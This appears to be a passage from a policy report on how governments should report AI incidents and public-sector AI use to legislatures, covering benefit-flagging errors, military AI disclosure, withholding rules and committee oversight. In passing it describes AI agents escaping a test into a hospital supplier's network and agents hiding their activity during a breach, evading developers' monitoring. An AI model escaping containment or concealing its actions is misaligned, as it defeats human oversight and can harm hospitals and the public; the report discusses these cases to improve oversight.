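| Complaints | Not given | 1,200, of which the department upheld 800 |
| Supplier | The contractor | The contractor and the developer of the underlying model |
| Cost | Not given | £7 million a year, against £5 million in overpayments stopped |

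A legislator learns from the list that the department uses AI in housing benefit and that the tool "helps staff". The report shows that four out of five people whose payments stopped had done nothing wrong. Staff caught only about 3% of the mistaken flags, so human review provided little protection. The tool also cost more than it saved.

A low number of complaints could hide many mistakes. In this example, there was only about one complaint for every 13 people whose correct claims the department had stopped. Some of these people may not have known that AI was involved or that they could complain.

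The error figure needs a comparison too. If random checks found mistakes in 4% of all claims, a flag that is right 20% of the time would be five times better than picking claims at random. But about 16,000 claims would contain mistakes, and the tool would have found only 3,900 of them. A legislator could reasonably conclude that the tool was useful for choosing which claims to read first but not accurate enough to justify stopping anyone's payment.

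The US inventory form has fields for the vendor's name and whether people can appeal, but none for the number of people who appeal, the number affected, error rates, complaints, overrides or cost. The UK standard comes closer, because its detailed tier covers the scale of use and the role of human reviewers. But its records still describe a tool rather than what happened in a particular year.

### The contents of a section on state use

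Reporting in this detail takes staff time, and a committee could not absorb the results for 445 systems. The annual report could give full figures for the 20 or so systems that affect the most people or can do them the most harm, and refer readers to a public register for the rest. It should contain:

- figures like those in the right-hand column of the table, using the same measures every year;
- any system that influences decisions about a person's income, liberty, health or immigration status, even if an official makes the final decision;
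- systems that the government stopped using, relabelled as less risky or removed from the register, with the reason;
- safeguards that officials waived, and for how long;
- agencies that filed late or not at all.

Some departments won't know their AI tools' error rates. Ministers should say so in the report, so that a committee can ask why a department relies on a tool it hasn't measured. Attacks on government systems belong with the incidents rather than here, unless the state's own AI caused or worsened them.

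### Should military and intelligence uses be exempt?

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 showed that Congress had arranged to be told little about the Pentagon's use of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the background. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but it has not publicly described the full range of uses. Press reports later indicated that it had used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

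Much of what the public knows about these uses came from journalists and from Anthropic's statements about the military's use of Claude. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventories. The autonomous weapons report would not have covered Claude's reported role either, because the department is not publicly known to have put any frontier model in such a weapon. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the department's use of AI models.

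The order to stop using Anthropic's products also shows why the supplier's name matters. To judge how much disruption the order would cause, a legislator would have needed to know which services depended on Claude. Brookings cites a press report that the Pentagon used Claude through a contract with Palantir, a software company. A register that named only the contractor would have omitted Anthropic.

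Governments have three main options for reporting on military and intelligence uses.

The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the American inventories exclude the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Secrecy has a purpose, because if a list showed that an air force had bought AI to recognise decoy tanks, an enemy would know to build better decoys. But the American exemption covers the whole Defense Department, so it hides software that books medical appointments as well as software that helps to choose targets. The inventory rules already exempt AI in national security systems at any agency, and that exemption alone would protect the targeting software.

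**Ministers could report only totals.** When a US agency waives a safeguard for a secret use of AI, it must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many safeguards it waived for each. This rule covers the Defense Department but not the intelligence agencies. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner similarly publishes yearly figures on secret surveillance. Totals reveal little to an enemy, and a sudden rise gives legislators a reason to ask questions. But legislators can't judge the answers without knowing what the systems do.

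**Disclosure to a cleared committee.** Section 1066 lets the Pentagon put secret details in a classified annex for the defence committees. Congress strengthened this arrangement in the 2026 defence authorisation act. The act's provision *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the Secretary to tell those committees within 30 days when officials waive the rules on autonomous weapons, and to explain why and for how long. The notice matters because a single official, the Deputy Secretary, can waive the senior review for "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

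Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would extend disclosure beyond weapons. It covers AI that supports lethal targeting, cyber operations outside the department's own systems, and analysis of individuals inside the United States, among other uses. The Secretary would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment in each category, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The notice would describe the tests and safeguards and identify the officials accountable for the system. The committees would also receive a yearly briefing.

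The bill's main weakness is that it requires notice only for the first deployment in a category. Suppose the Pentagon told the committees in March that it would use AI to recommend targets. If it switched to a different company's model in June, or began using the system in a new war, the rule would not clearly require another notice. The yearly briefing might cover the change, but only months later. Requiring a new notice for any major change of model or mission would close this gap.

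Congress could add such rules to the 2027 defence authorisation act. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved provisions on military AI in the summer, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes negotiations between the two chambers over the final text. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that Democrats take control of the defence committees on 3 January 2027, under a Republican president. Written deadlines and required contents for reports will matter more from that date.

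For weapons and intelligence, the best of these options is for ministers to disclose uses to a cleared committee and publish totals. The committee can examine particular systems, while other legislators and the public can see whether the number of secret uses or waivers is growing. Ordinary administrative software in the same agencies should go in the public register.

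## Who should write the report, and what may be withheld?

The agency that receives developers' reports should write the yearly account of AI incidents, because it knows the most about them. An independent commissioner should check that account and write the chapter on the state's own use of AI, and a minister should have to reply to both. California and New York rely on the agency alone. Both states forbid the agency to include certain information, and neither requires it to tell lawmakers when it has left something out. Under the UK's surveillance law, the prime minister must tell Parliament whether any part of the commissioner's yearly report has been left out.

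### Three possible authors

| Author | What the author knows | What the author may prefer to leave out | Who answers lawmakers' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | What officials pass up, and what the government decided | The department's slow or mistaken decisions | The minister |
| Regulator | Developers' reports and its own investigations | Warnings it missed, and criticism of companies whose cooperation it needs | Agency officials |
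| Independent commissioner | Whatever the commissioner can inspect or demand | Less than the others, but perhaps criticism of whoever sets the budget | The commissioner on the findings, a minister on the response |

The agencies in California and New York are both part of the executive branch. California's governor appoints the head of the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's governor appoints the Superintendent of Financial Services, to whom that state's office answers. Last summer, California's Office decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold. If that was a mistake, the Office would have to admit it in its own report, whereas a commissioner writing the report would have no earlier decision to defend.

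An outsider may be willing to report problems that a minister would have little reason to mention. In Canada, the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve certain intelligence activities before they go ahead. According to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2025 Annual Report tabled in Parliament* (2026), he fully approved 13 of the 14 authorisations he received in 2025. He approved the other only in part, because the minister had not explained how some otherwise unlawful acts would comply with the law.

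Executive authors can be quicker, though. On 1 April 2026, the US Director of National Intelligence published figures on surveillance during 2025 (Collins 2026, *ODNI Transparency Report Reveals Increased FISA Activity in 2025*). The British commissioner's report on the same year appeared on 29 October, according to F-News' *Geheimdienst-Blamage*. The American document consists largely of statistics, which take less time to compile than the findings of hundreds of inspections.

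### What California and New York withhold

California's Office "shall not include" information in its annual report that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or the national security of the United States, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. It must also omit anything that federal or state law prohibits it from disclosing. The word "would" sets a fairly high bar, so a remote chance of a competitor learning something from the information should not be enough to justify withholding it. But the Office applies the test itself, and it will often have to rely on the developer to tell it what counts as a trade secret.

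New York's withholding clause, published by the New York State Senate, is almost identical to California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over New York's bill with a text copied nearly verbatim from California's law. Legislators then bargained for stronger terms and got a shorter deadline for developers, but the withholding clause changed little.

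Neither law requires the agency to tell legislators that it has left something out. If the report doesn't give the cause of an incident, legislators can't tell whether the agency didn't know the cause or chose to withhold it. A public-records request won't help them find out, because both states exempt developers' incident reports and their summaries of the risks of internal use.

New York's rules on withholding information are stricter for companies than for its own office. A developer that removes information from a published safety document must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The New York State Senate could apply the same rule to the office's annual report by adding a sentence to the law. Until then, the office could voluntarily include a note about omissions, and California's office could do the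 same.

California's law also treats trade secrets differently depending on the document that contains them. The Office may send the Legislature a developer's incident report, trade secrets included, as long as it has "strongly" considered the risks, but it may not put those trade secrets in the annual report. A committee could therefore ask for the incident report, though it would first need some reason to suspect that the annual report had left something out.

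### The UK's surveillance commissioner

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 regulates phone tapping, hacking and other covert surveillance by British public bodies. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, is a former senior judge who oversees more than 600 of them, including the intelligence agencies MI5 and GCHQ. The Act's provisions on *Reports and investigation and information powers* set out how his findings reach Parliament:

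1. After the end of each year, the commissioner reports to the prime minister "as soon as reasonably practicable". The report must cover how often authorities used their powers, with what results, and what errors they made.
2. The prime minister may exclude a passage after consulting the commissioner. The grounds are the public interest, national security, serious crime, the country's economic well-being and the continued work of the authorities under review.
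3. The prime minister must publish the rest and lay it before Parliament, with a statement on whether anything is missing.

The results are surprisingly detailed for such a secret subject. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 333 errors by the three main intelligence agencies, up from 222 the year before. MI5 made 203 of them. Its errors in handling large collections of personal data rose from 43 to 113, mainly because it had begun to check its records more thoroughly, and most were typing mistakes. MI5 also reported that some hidden cameras had kept taking pictures after permission had expired.

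The report names organisations when they fail. MI5 and GCHQ could not find a considerable number of USB sticks, laptops and similar devices, some of which may have held top secret material. A year later, the commissioner reported GCHQ's estimate that it could not account for thousands of them, according to TechRadar's *GCHQ has apparently lost thousands of storage devices in recent years*. The housing ministry had used informants through contractors, without authorisation, while investigating dangerous cladding. These disclosures did not show an enemy how to break into anything. An AI agency could likewise report that a company's monitoring had failed without explaining how to evade it.

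When Keir Starmer, then prime minister, laid the 2024 report before Parliament, he said it contained nothing too sensitive to publish (Hansard, 2025). Nine years earlier, as an opposition spokesman, he had tried to stop prime ministers from deciding what to withhold. His amendments would have made the commissioner report directly to Parliament and decide what to exclude, but only where publication created a significant risk of death or serious injury (TheyWorkForYou, *Annual and other reports*, 2016). He withdrew them after a minister offered to consider the matter further, and the Act left the decision with the prime minister.

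A truthful statement that nothing was left out of a report can still mislead. In earlier years the commissioner put some sensitive details in a separate letter to the prime minister. Those details were never in the report, so nobody had to declare that they had been left out. Leveson wrote no such letter for 2024, and Parliament knows this only because he chose to mention it.

An independent author also depends on what others disclose. After an inspection in November 2023, the Foreign Office refused to show Leveson documents it had cited in applications for covert operations overseas. The foreign secretary upheld the refusal in July 2024, the first time any public authority had denied the commissioner a document. The next foreign secretary handed over the documents in September, after Leveson used his legal power to demand them.

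That power is of little use when an agency gives a false answer. MI5 wrongly told the commissioner's office that it had neither confirmed nor denied an informant's role. One of its officers had discussed it with a BBC journalist. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes how MI5 misled the commissioner and the courts. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, then promised to strengthen her oversight of MI5, according to LBC's *MI5 under scrutiny after report finds 'serious failings'*. Only a minister could answer for the government's response to the commissioner's findings.

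An AI commissioner would face the same problem with both developers and departments, and would need to inspect their logs as well as read their answers. Inspections cost money. The Home Secretary sets the budget for Leveson's office and also approves many of the surveillance warrants it reviews. That budget was £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before. New York has a partial solution. Large developers there must share the cost of running the state's AI office, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A similar levy could pay for a commissioner, as long as neither the companies nor the ministers under review set the amount.

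### How secret material reaches legislators

A classified annex lets an agency withhold details from the public while still sharing them with some legislators. The law usually requires an unclassified main report and allows secret details in a separate annex, as it does for the Pentagon's report on autonomous weapons. Members of the receiving committee read the annex in a secure room and question officials in private. They can't discuss the contents with the public or with colleagues who lack access.

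The US president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but can limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders. Legislators get access because they hold office, but their staff need security clearances. The executive doesn't automatically have the final say on what stays secret. The Senate committee can vote to publish secret information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide, though senators have rarely, if ever, used this procedure.

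The AI laws in California and New York do not provide for an annex, so information withheld from the annual report on security grounds may reach no legislator unless the agency chooses to forward an incident report.

The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, whom Parliament appoints from the prime minister's nominees. It can read secret material and question the heads of the intelligence agencies. Before publishing a report, it must send the text to the prime minister, who can require it to remove passages that would harm the agencies' work. The committee must state whether anything is missing, and it marks each gap with asterisks, which don't show how much text it removed.

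The committee also depends on the executive for money and staff. The Cabinet Office, parts of which the committee oversees, cut the committee's budget from £1.84 million to £1.425 million and its staff from about 15 posts to nine in 2024/25, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Press Notice* (2025). The government has since agreed to more staff. The committee also complained that ministers had not updated the list of organisations it can examine. Newer security teams in other departments can fall outside its remit, and the committees that cover those departments are not equipped to examine secret work fully. An AI team in the science department could easily escape full scrutiny for these reasons.

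### The Russia report

The executive can keep information from Parliament by delaying a report, even without redacting it, as the ISC's report on Russia shows. The committee sent the finished report, which covered Russian espionage and interference in British politics, to Prime Minister Boris Johnson on 17 October 2019, after the intelligence agencies had reviewed the text. The committee's chair, Dominic Grieve, expected clearance within about ten working days, but the government had not cleared the report when Parliament dissolved on 6 November for a general election. The government said the review was taking a normal amount of time.

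Johnson cleared the report on 13 December, the day after he won the election. By then no committee existed to publish it. The government did not finish appointing a new one until July 2020, and the report came out on 21 July, 278 days after Johnson received it. Voters in the December election had therefore been unable to read its criticism of the government for not seeking evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 Brexit referendum.

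Nobody has proved that Johnson delayed the report to avoid embarrassment. A fixed deadline would have made his motives matter much less, because he would have had to identify the passages he objected to and let the rest be published. A clearance deadline would not have helped with the delay after the election, because the committee no longer existed. Parliament would also have needed a rule allowing someone else, such as the Speaker, to publish a cleared report. The same gap occurred in 2024, when another election left Parliament without an ISC for 200 days, from 30 May, when the old committee was dissolved, until 16 December.

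The surveillance commissioner's reports also have no deadline for publication. According to IPCO's *Annual Reports*, the reports for 2017 to 2024 came out about 11 to 17 months after the end of the year they covered. The prime minister received the 2024 report on 24 July 2025 and published it 145 days later. But most of the delay came earlier, while the commissioner's office was writing the report, so even an independent author needs a deadline.

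California's law does better on timing, at least as written. The Office must send its report to the Legislature and the Governor, and the law does not require the Governor to clear it first.

### Do trade secrets need the same protection as state secrets?

California and New York list trade secrets alongside national security, under the same ban on disclosure. Developers have a reasonable case for strong protection. In California, a trade secret is broadly information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Publication permanently destroys that value. If a company's incident report explained how it trained or monitored its agents, a rival could copy in a week methods that had taken the company a year to develop. Developers might also write vaguer reports if they expected competitors to read them. A training method that helps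 a rival company could also help a hostile state.

These arguments support keeping technical methods out of public reports, but legislators seldom need to know those methods. The table sorts what the agency might know about the earlier example, in which an agent escapes from a test into the network of a hospital software supplier.

| Fact | Is it likely to be a trade secret? | Who should be told? |
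|---|---|---|
| When the agent escaped, and when the developer noticed | No | Everyone |
| How many hospitals lost services | No | Everyone |
| That the developer's monitoring failed | No, though it is embarrassing | Everyone |
| How the monitoring software works | Probably | A committee, in confidence, if it needs to know |
| The training method that made the agent persistent | Probably | Same |
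| An unrepaired flaw in the hospitals' software | No, but publication would be dangerous | The hospitals at once, and the public after the repair |

The first three facts would let a committee ask why the developer took so long to notice and whether other hospitals were at risk. These facts could damage the developer's reputation, but that doesn't make them trade secrets. After the Hugging Face breach, outside investigators published how many OpenAI agents had taken part and how the agents had hidden their activity. OpenAI could let the public learn this without revealing how to build its models.

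The harms also differ. A leaked trade secret mainly costs one company money, and a court can order compensation, whereas a leaked method for attacking hospital computers could kill people. If a training method would help a hostile state, the agency can withhold it on national security grounds, so the trade secret rule doesn't need to cover it.

The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the public, but it expressly gives them no authority to withhold information from Congress. A company's secret can also remain legally protected when officials share it under a duty of confidence. State lawmakers could copy this approach by excluding trade secrets only from the public version of the annual report and letting a committee read the full version.

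### Rules that would limit withholding

A **stated-reasons** rule is the least burdensome, and New York already applies one to developers. An agency would have to give its ground for each omission. Officials could repeat a stock phrase such as "trade secrets" every year, but this would be harder if developers reporting an incident had to mark each claimed secret and explain its commercial value. A company would struggle to explain, for example, how competitors could profit from knowing the date of a break-in.

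**A count of omissions** would improve on the British yes-or-no statement, because one missing sentence and 40 missing pages both produce a "yes". The count should include anything the author moved to a private letter or a secret annex, or the agency could report no omissions by putting the material elsewhere. A rise from two omissions to 30 would give a committee a reason to ask questions even if it could not see the text.

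Independent review matters most, because someone other than the report's author would read the withheld passages. In Britain, the prime minister must consult the commissioner but can ignore the advice. A stronger rule would let the reviewer decide on trade secrets and leave the final decision on national security to a minister, who would have to tell the committee about any disagreement with the reviewer. Starmer's proposed test of danger to life would be too strict for AI, because it could force the agency to publish an unrepaired flaw in a bank's software if nobody was likely to be hurt. Serious harm to people, property or essential services would be a better test.

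The reviewer would need a time limit as well. After the investigation into MI5's false evidence, the commissioner's office gave a secret version of its report to the prime minister, the Home Secretary and the courts on 6 July 2026 and published an open one ten days later. A state agency with a short report on AI incidents could reasonably have 30 days.

**Later release** suits information that is dangerous or valuable only for a while. An agency could publish the details of a software flaw once the owner had fixed it. Trade secrets could stay confidential for two years, or longer if the developer showed they still had commercial value. New York's five-year rule requires developers to keep the original text of their published documents, but not to release it.

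With all four rules in force, the note at the end of an annual report might read:

The Office left out six passages. Three contain trade secrets, two describe a flaw that the developer is still repairing, and one concerns a criminal investigation. The independent reviewer agreed with five of these decisions but thought one of the trade secrets should be public. The committee has received all six passages in confidence. The Office will reconsider the passages on the flaw by 1 July and the others within two years.

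## Can parliamentary committees use such reports?

Committees can use regular reports well, but only if they notice when the reports arrive and ask questions about them. The US Congress and the California Legislature often do neither. In Britain, members of all the main parties have used yearly reports on climate policy, while yearly reports on arms exports went to committees that struggled to agree. In 2026, legislators in Australia and the UK held three major hearings on AI without any regular government report to work from.

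### Reports to Congress

Congress asks for far more reports than it can keep track of. It was due to receive 303 in 1928, and Representative Fiorello La Guardia suggested abolishing 300 of them. By 2014 the official list had 4,291, according to the Washington Post's *Unrequired Reading* (2014). Two were annual reports about the Soviet Union, which had dissolved in 1991. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) found 3,359 reporting requirements in the laws of a single two-year Congress, counting one-off reports and short notices. The Service's researchers knew of no way to get a complete count.

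Without a full list, nobody can calculate how many reports arrive late or not at all. GAO's *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) concluded that Congress did not properly record the reports it received, follow up on late ones or monitor their use. Audits of individual departments provide partial figures. For example, GAO found that the State Department missed a 120-day legal deadline for publishing international agreements about half the time.

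GAO's *Defense Management* (2022) reported that new reporting requirements for the Defense Department rose from 513 in 2000 to 1,429 in 2020, and that officials could take three to six months to identify each one and assign it to an office. If a report is due 180 days after a law passes, that time could run out before anyone starts writing. An AI law can avoid this delay by naming the office responsible, as California's and New York's laws do.

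California's state agencies have a poor record of reporting to the Legislature. CalMatters counted 867 reports that agencies owed between 1 January and 9 December 2024. State law requires agencies to file these reports with the Office of Legislative Counsel, but they had filed only 138 there, and 68 of those were late. Only 70 reports, or about 8%, were therefore filed correctly and on time. The share finished on time is probably higher, because some agencies said they had completed their reports but filed them incorrectly.

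A bill described in CalMatters' *AB 733* (2025) would have required every state agency to send the Legislature a yearly list of its overdue reports, with the status of each. The bill failed in February 2026, so it could go unnoticed if the first AI incident report does not arrive by its due date of 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) regularly writes reports and lists nine for 2025, several of them on cybersecurity. But in August 2026 its page showed none for 2026, although the Assembly had received one in July.

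There is less evidence about whether anyone reads the reports, and most of it is anecdotal. The Post followed a yearly report on the enforcement of a ban on importing dog and cat fur. At least 15 officials in six offices worked on it, and none of the seven committees that received it reported finding it useful. A former congressman said his staff often threw reports away, hoping somebody else would read them. But the Post also found that reports on Medicare's finances and the war in Afghanistan were well read. Both concerned decisions about money and troops that Congress had to keep making. An AI report may have more readers if it arrives when lawmakers are deciding whether to change the definition of an incident or how much to spend on the office that investigates incidents.

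Late reports make hearings less useful. In 2023 California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers, complained that reports on wildfire prevention spending were overdue. Helen Kerstein, one of its analysts, said at a hearing that it was hard to hold an effective hearing without the reports.

### What the 2022 law changed

Even a finished report could be hard to find. POGO's *Revealing the Lost World of Government Reports* described congressional staff phoning agencies to find reports only a few months old, because an agency might have delivered just a few copies to one committee. In 2022 Congress passed the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act to fix this. Agencies must now send many of their reports to the Government Publishing Office (GPO) between 30 and 60 days after sending them to Congress, according to GPO's *Congressionally Mandated Reports*. The GPO then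 posts them on a public website.

GPO (2026) announced that the collection had passed 1,000 reports from 90 agencies by May 2026, double the number 18 months earlier. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Evaluating CMRA Compliance* (2026) compared the collection with the official list of reports agencies must submit, and matched at least one report to 266 of the list's 3,297 requirements, or about 8%. This is not a compliance rate, because the law exempts some reports, others may not have been due yet, and the researchers had to use a language model to match documents that share no reference number. But they concluded that most of the reports that probably belong in the collection are missing, however strictly one reads the law.

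The comparison also found faults in the official list. The researchers could not match 395 of the deposited reports, including the Education Department's flagship annual report, to any entry. Most of the list is printed sideways, and their software missed six upright pages containing 47 requirements, including every report the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must submit. An AI report could be missed just as easily, so a committee that depends on one should put the due date in its own calendar.

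Publication helps journalists and researchers read reports that committees ignore, but it doesn't reduce the number of reports. Congress has considered bills to remove outdated recurring reports. The Congressional Research Service (2024) warned that under one such bill, the White House budget office would probably still check agencies' proposals for removal against the president's policy preferences. An administration that disliked reporting on AI could propose removing the AI report. A reporting requirement that expires after a fixed period, such as five years, would be safer because legislators themselves would decide whether to renew it.

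### Arms exports and climate change

The British government has published yearly reports on arms exports since 1999, and a 2002 law made them compulsory. They give detailed figures on the licences that ministers granted and refused, by country and type of equipment. Four Commons committees, covering defence, foreign affairs, international development and trade, examined the reports jointly and later became known as the Committees on Arms Export Controls.

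The four committees worked together because arms sales concern all four subjects, but the arrangement was hard to run. Members already had full workloads on their own committees, each committee had to send enough members for a joint meeting to count, and all four had to agree on one text. In 2016 they could not agree about sales to Saudi Arabia, which was bombing Yemen. The business and international development committees called on the government to suspend sales. The foreign affairs committee said in a separate report that the courts should first decide whether the sales were lawful, so ministers could cite whichever report suited them.

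Timing was another weakness. The yearly report described licences that ministers had already granted, so by the time the committees discussed a sale, the weapons had often left the country. The figures also didn't show whether a particular licence was a mistake. Members had to work that out themselves, and ministers were reluctant to discuss individual cases.

The joint committees ended in early 2024, when the Business and Trade Committee took over their work. It later set up a sub-committee on economic security, arms and export controls. Four committees no longer have to agree, but arms exports now compete with other subjects for members' time. In May 2026 the sub-committee was taking evidence on critical minerals, according to Beyond the Vote's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*. The parent committee, now renamed, also leads much of the Commons' work on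 AI, so a yearly AI report sent there would also have to compete for members' time.

Climate policy has worked better. The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts with its own analysts. The committee must report to Parliament by 30 June each year on whether the UK is on course to meet its legal limits on emissions, and the government must respond by 15 October.

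*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) covers every mention of the expert committee in parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018. All the major parties used the committee's work, and its influence grew over time. Politicians cited it to hold the government to account and to argue for stronger policies, including in debates about energy and spending on flood defences. The researchers found little evidence that ministers used the experts mainly to justify decisions already made. They describe the committee chiefly as a "knowledge broker", meaning a trusted supplier of information.

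The study measures what politicians said in debates, which is easier to count than what governments did as a result. The Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* describes the effect of such advice on policy as a major gap in the evidence, which a newer study has begun to fill. The expert committee also gives advice throughout the year, so we can't attribute all the mentions to its yearly progress reports.

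Climate policy was also an easier subject. Almost every MP who voted on the 2008 Act supported it, whereas arms sales to Saudi Arabia divided members within and between parties. Still, the design of the reports probably helped. The arms reports came from the ministers who had granted the licences, and they listed decisions without assessing them. The climate reports come from outsiders who say whether the government is on course, so an MP has a question to ask without analysing the data first.

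A committee needs funding to stay independent. In a 2018 report, Averchenkova and colleagues attributed the committee's success to careful analysis and close contact with Parliament and others outside it. They also warned that funding cuts and delays in recruiting experts could undermine it, according to Research Professional News (2018).

### What select committees achieve

The best-known study of whether Commons committees change policy is Meghan Benton and Meg Russell's *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013). They followed seven select committees from 1997 to 2010. They coded a large sample of the committees' recommendations by subject and by how much change each would require, then compared these with the government's replies and later actions. They also interviewed more than 50 people, including committee members, ministers and officials.

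The government accepted about 40% of the recommendations aimed at it and implemented a similar share. Recommendations for small changes were more likely to succeed, but about a third of those for significant changes still did.

Benton and Russell were rightly cautious about these figures. A committee could raise its score by recommending what ministers already planned to do. Its score could also suffer if it recommended an idea early, since governments sometimes adopt an idea years after rejecting it. If ministers accepted only one of an AI committee's ten recommendations, and it was to count near misses, that could matter more than accepting nine about the layout of a website.

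In interviews, the researchers found kinds of influence that counting recommendations cannot measure. Committees brought evidence together, drew attention to neglected subjects, settled disagreements between departments and exposed failures. Officials also behaved differently because they expected to face questions, an effect the researchers called "generating fear". The AI Security Institute's letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026 may be an example. The prime minister asked for its publication on the day he was due before the Liaison Committee. Without that appearance, MPs might have waited much longer to read it.

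Hearings can also have measurable effects. In *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, Ban and Hill (2025) found that congressional hearings led to fewer improper payments, which US agencies make to contractors and claimants by mistake, but that the reduction was small compared with the total. They could measure this partly because agencies have to publish yearly estimates of these payments. No comparable series exists for AI incidents, so nobody can yet show whether hearings on AI make them less common.

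### Three hearings on AI in 2026

When members of an Australian parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI in Sydney in October, they knew what ministers had told the public about the Medicare breach, including that OpenAI had noticed it in August. They didn't have the emails between OpenAI and the government agency, which were not released until 23 November.

Those emails contained the facts that would have been most useful in the hearing, such as the gap of at least 29 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and its message to the agency. The inquiry established that the Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime. But OpenAI said it had delayed because it was checking the facts, and members could have challenged that explanation much more effectively with a dated record of what the company knew. A two-page incident notice from the agency, sent before the hearing,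 would have given them enough information to do so.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence in London on 13 October. The committee had questioned Kanishka Narayan and two other ministers in July, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), so members already knew the subject. They also knew from the press that Anthropic had released a model in September without letting AISI test it first.

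The committee arranged its witnesses well. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Members then put that evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and AISI and senior officials appeared last. The chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that the session had revealed "disarray among the tech giants" over safety rules, and that officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. This is Byrne's own summary, and he was arguing for new rules.

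The committee's later report drew on its hearings to list weaknesses in the rules. According to SCL, members heard, for example, that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely. But former employees can describe only what they saw before they left, and company representatives choose what to volunteer. A government report before the hearings could have listed the models AISI had asked to test, the dates it received them, and the incidents companies had disclosed in confidence. Members could then have asked each company about a particular refusal or failure instead of its general approach to safety.

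Prime Minister Burnham gave the Liaison Committee new information when he appeared before it on 30 November. MPs already knew that a cyberattack had taken benefits services offline. According to LBC, he told them that the attackers had probably used AI, and he read out parts of AISI's letter and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI. He also admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give an AI minister a seat in the Cabinet.

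He chose to reveal much of this information, so the committee can take only some of the credit. MPs also had little chance to check it. His claim that November had more reports of AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined would be true if there were 13 reports against 12, or 1,300 against 1,200. A regular table of monthly figures would have shown the size of the problem and whether the National Cyber Security Centre had changed what it counts as AI-assisted.

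Earlier reports would have helped in all three cases. The Australian members needed a record of one incident, the Business Committee needed a list of tests and refusals, and the Liaison Committee needed monthly figures. A yearly report could have supplied the list and the older figures, but the Medicare breach and the November attacks were too recent to appear in one.

### Which conditions make a report useful?

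Seven conditions seem likely to help committees use such reports: a named committee, a fixed date, comparable figures, technical staff, the power to call witnesses, a duty on the government to respond, and time for debate. The table compares the two British cases and the two state AI laws on five of these. It leaves out witnesses and debate because all three legislatures can call witnesses and none of the four arrangements guarantees a debate.

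| Condition | Climate reports | Arms export reports | California's AI report | New York's AI report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named committee | None | Four, acting jointly until 2024 | None | Two |
| Fixed date | 30 June | Yearly, with no set day | 1 January, from 2027 | 1 January, from 2028 |
| Comparable figures | Yes, against legal targets | Yes, but with no target | Not required | Not required |
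| Technical staff | The expert committee's own analysts | Committee staff | None provided by the law | None provided by the law |
| Duty to respond | Government, by 15 October | Only to a committee's report, by convention | None | None |

Naming a committee to receive a report matters less than it might seem, since the climate reports succeeded without a named committee and the arms reports failed even with four. Most of the congressional requirements in the Congressional Research Service's survey name particular committees, yet committees still lose track of reports. However, a report sent to Congress as a whole generally reaches only one committee in each chamber, so other interested members may never see it. For AI, it is probably best to require one lead committee to examine the report and to send copies to any other committees that want it.

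If a report is due on a fixed calendar date, anyone can check whether the agency has met the deadline. The Congressional Research Service notes that checking is much harder when a deadline depends on an event that legislators can't see. The date also has to suit the legislature's timetable. California's deadline for introducing new bills usually falls in the second half of February, so a report on 1 January gives lawmakers about seven weeks to draft a bill. If the report arrives in April, they may have to wait until the following year.

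Both British cases had comparable figures, but the climate figures are more useful because the law sets a target and readers can see whether the country is missing it. AI incident counts are more like the arms figures. No law sets an acceptable number, so somebody has to judge what the counts mean, and legislators are more likely to trust that judgement if it comes from an independent reviewer.

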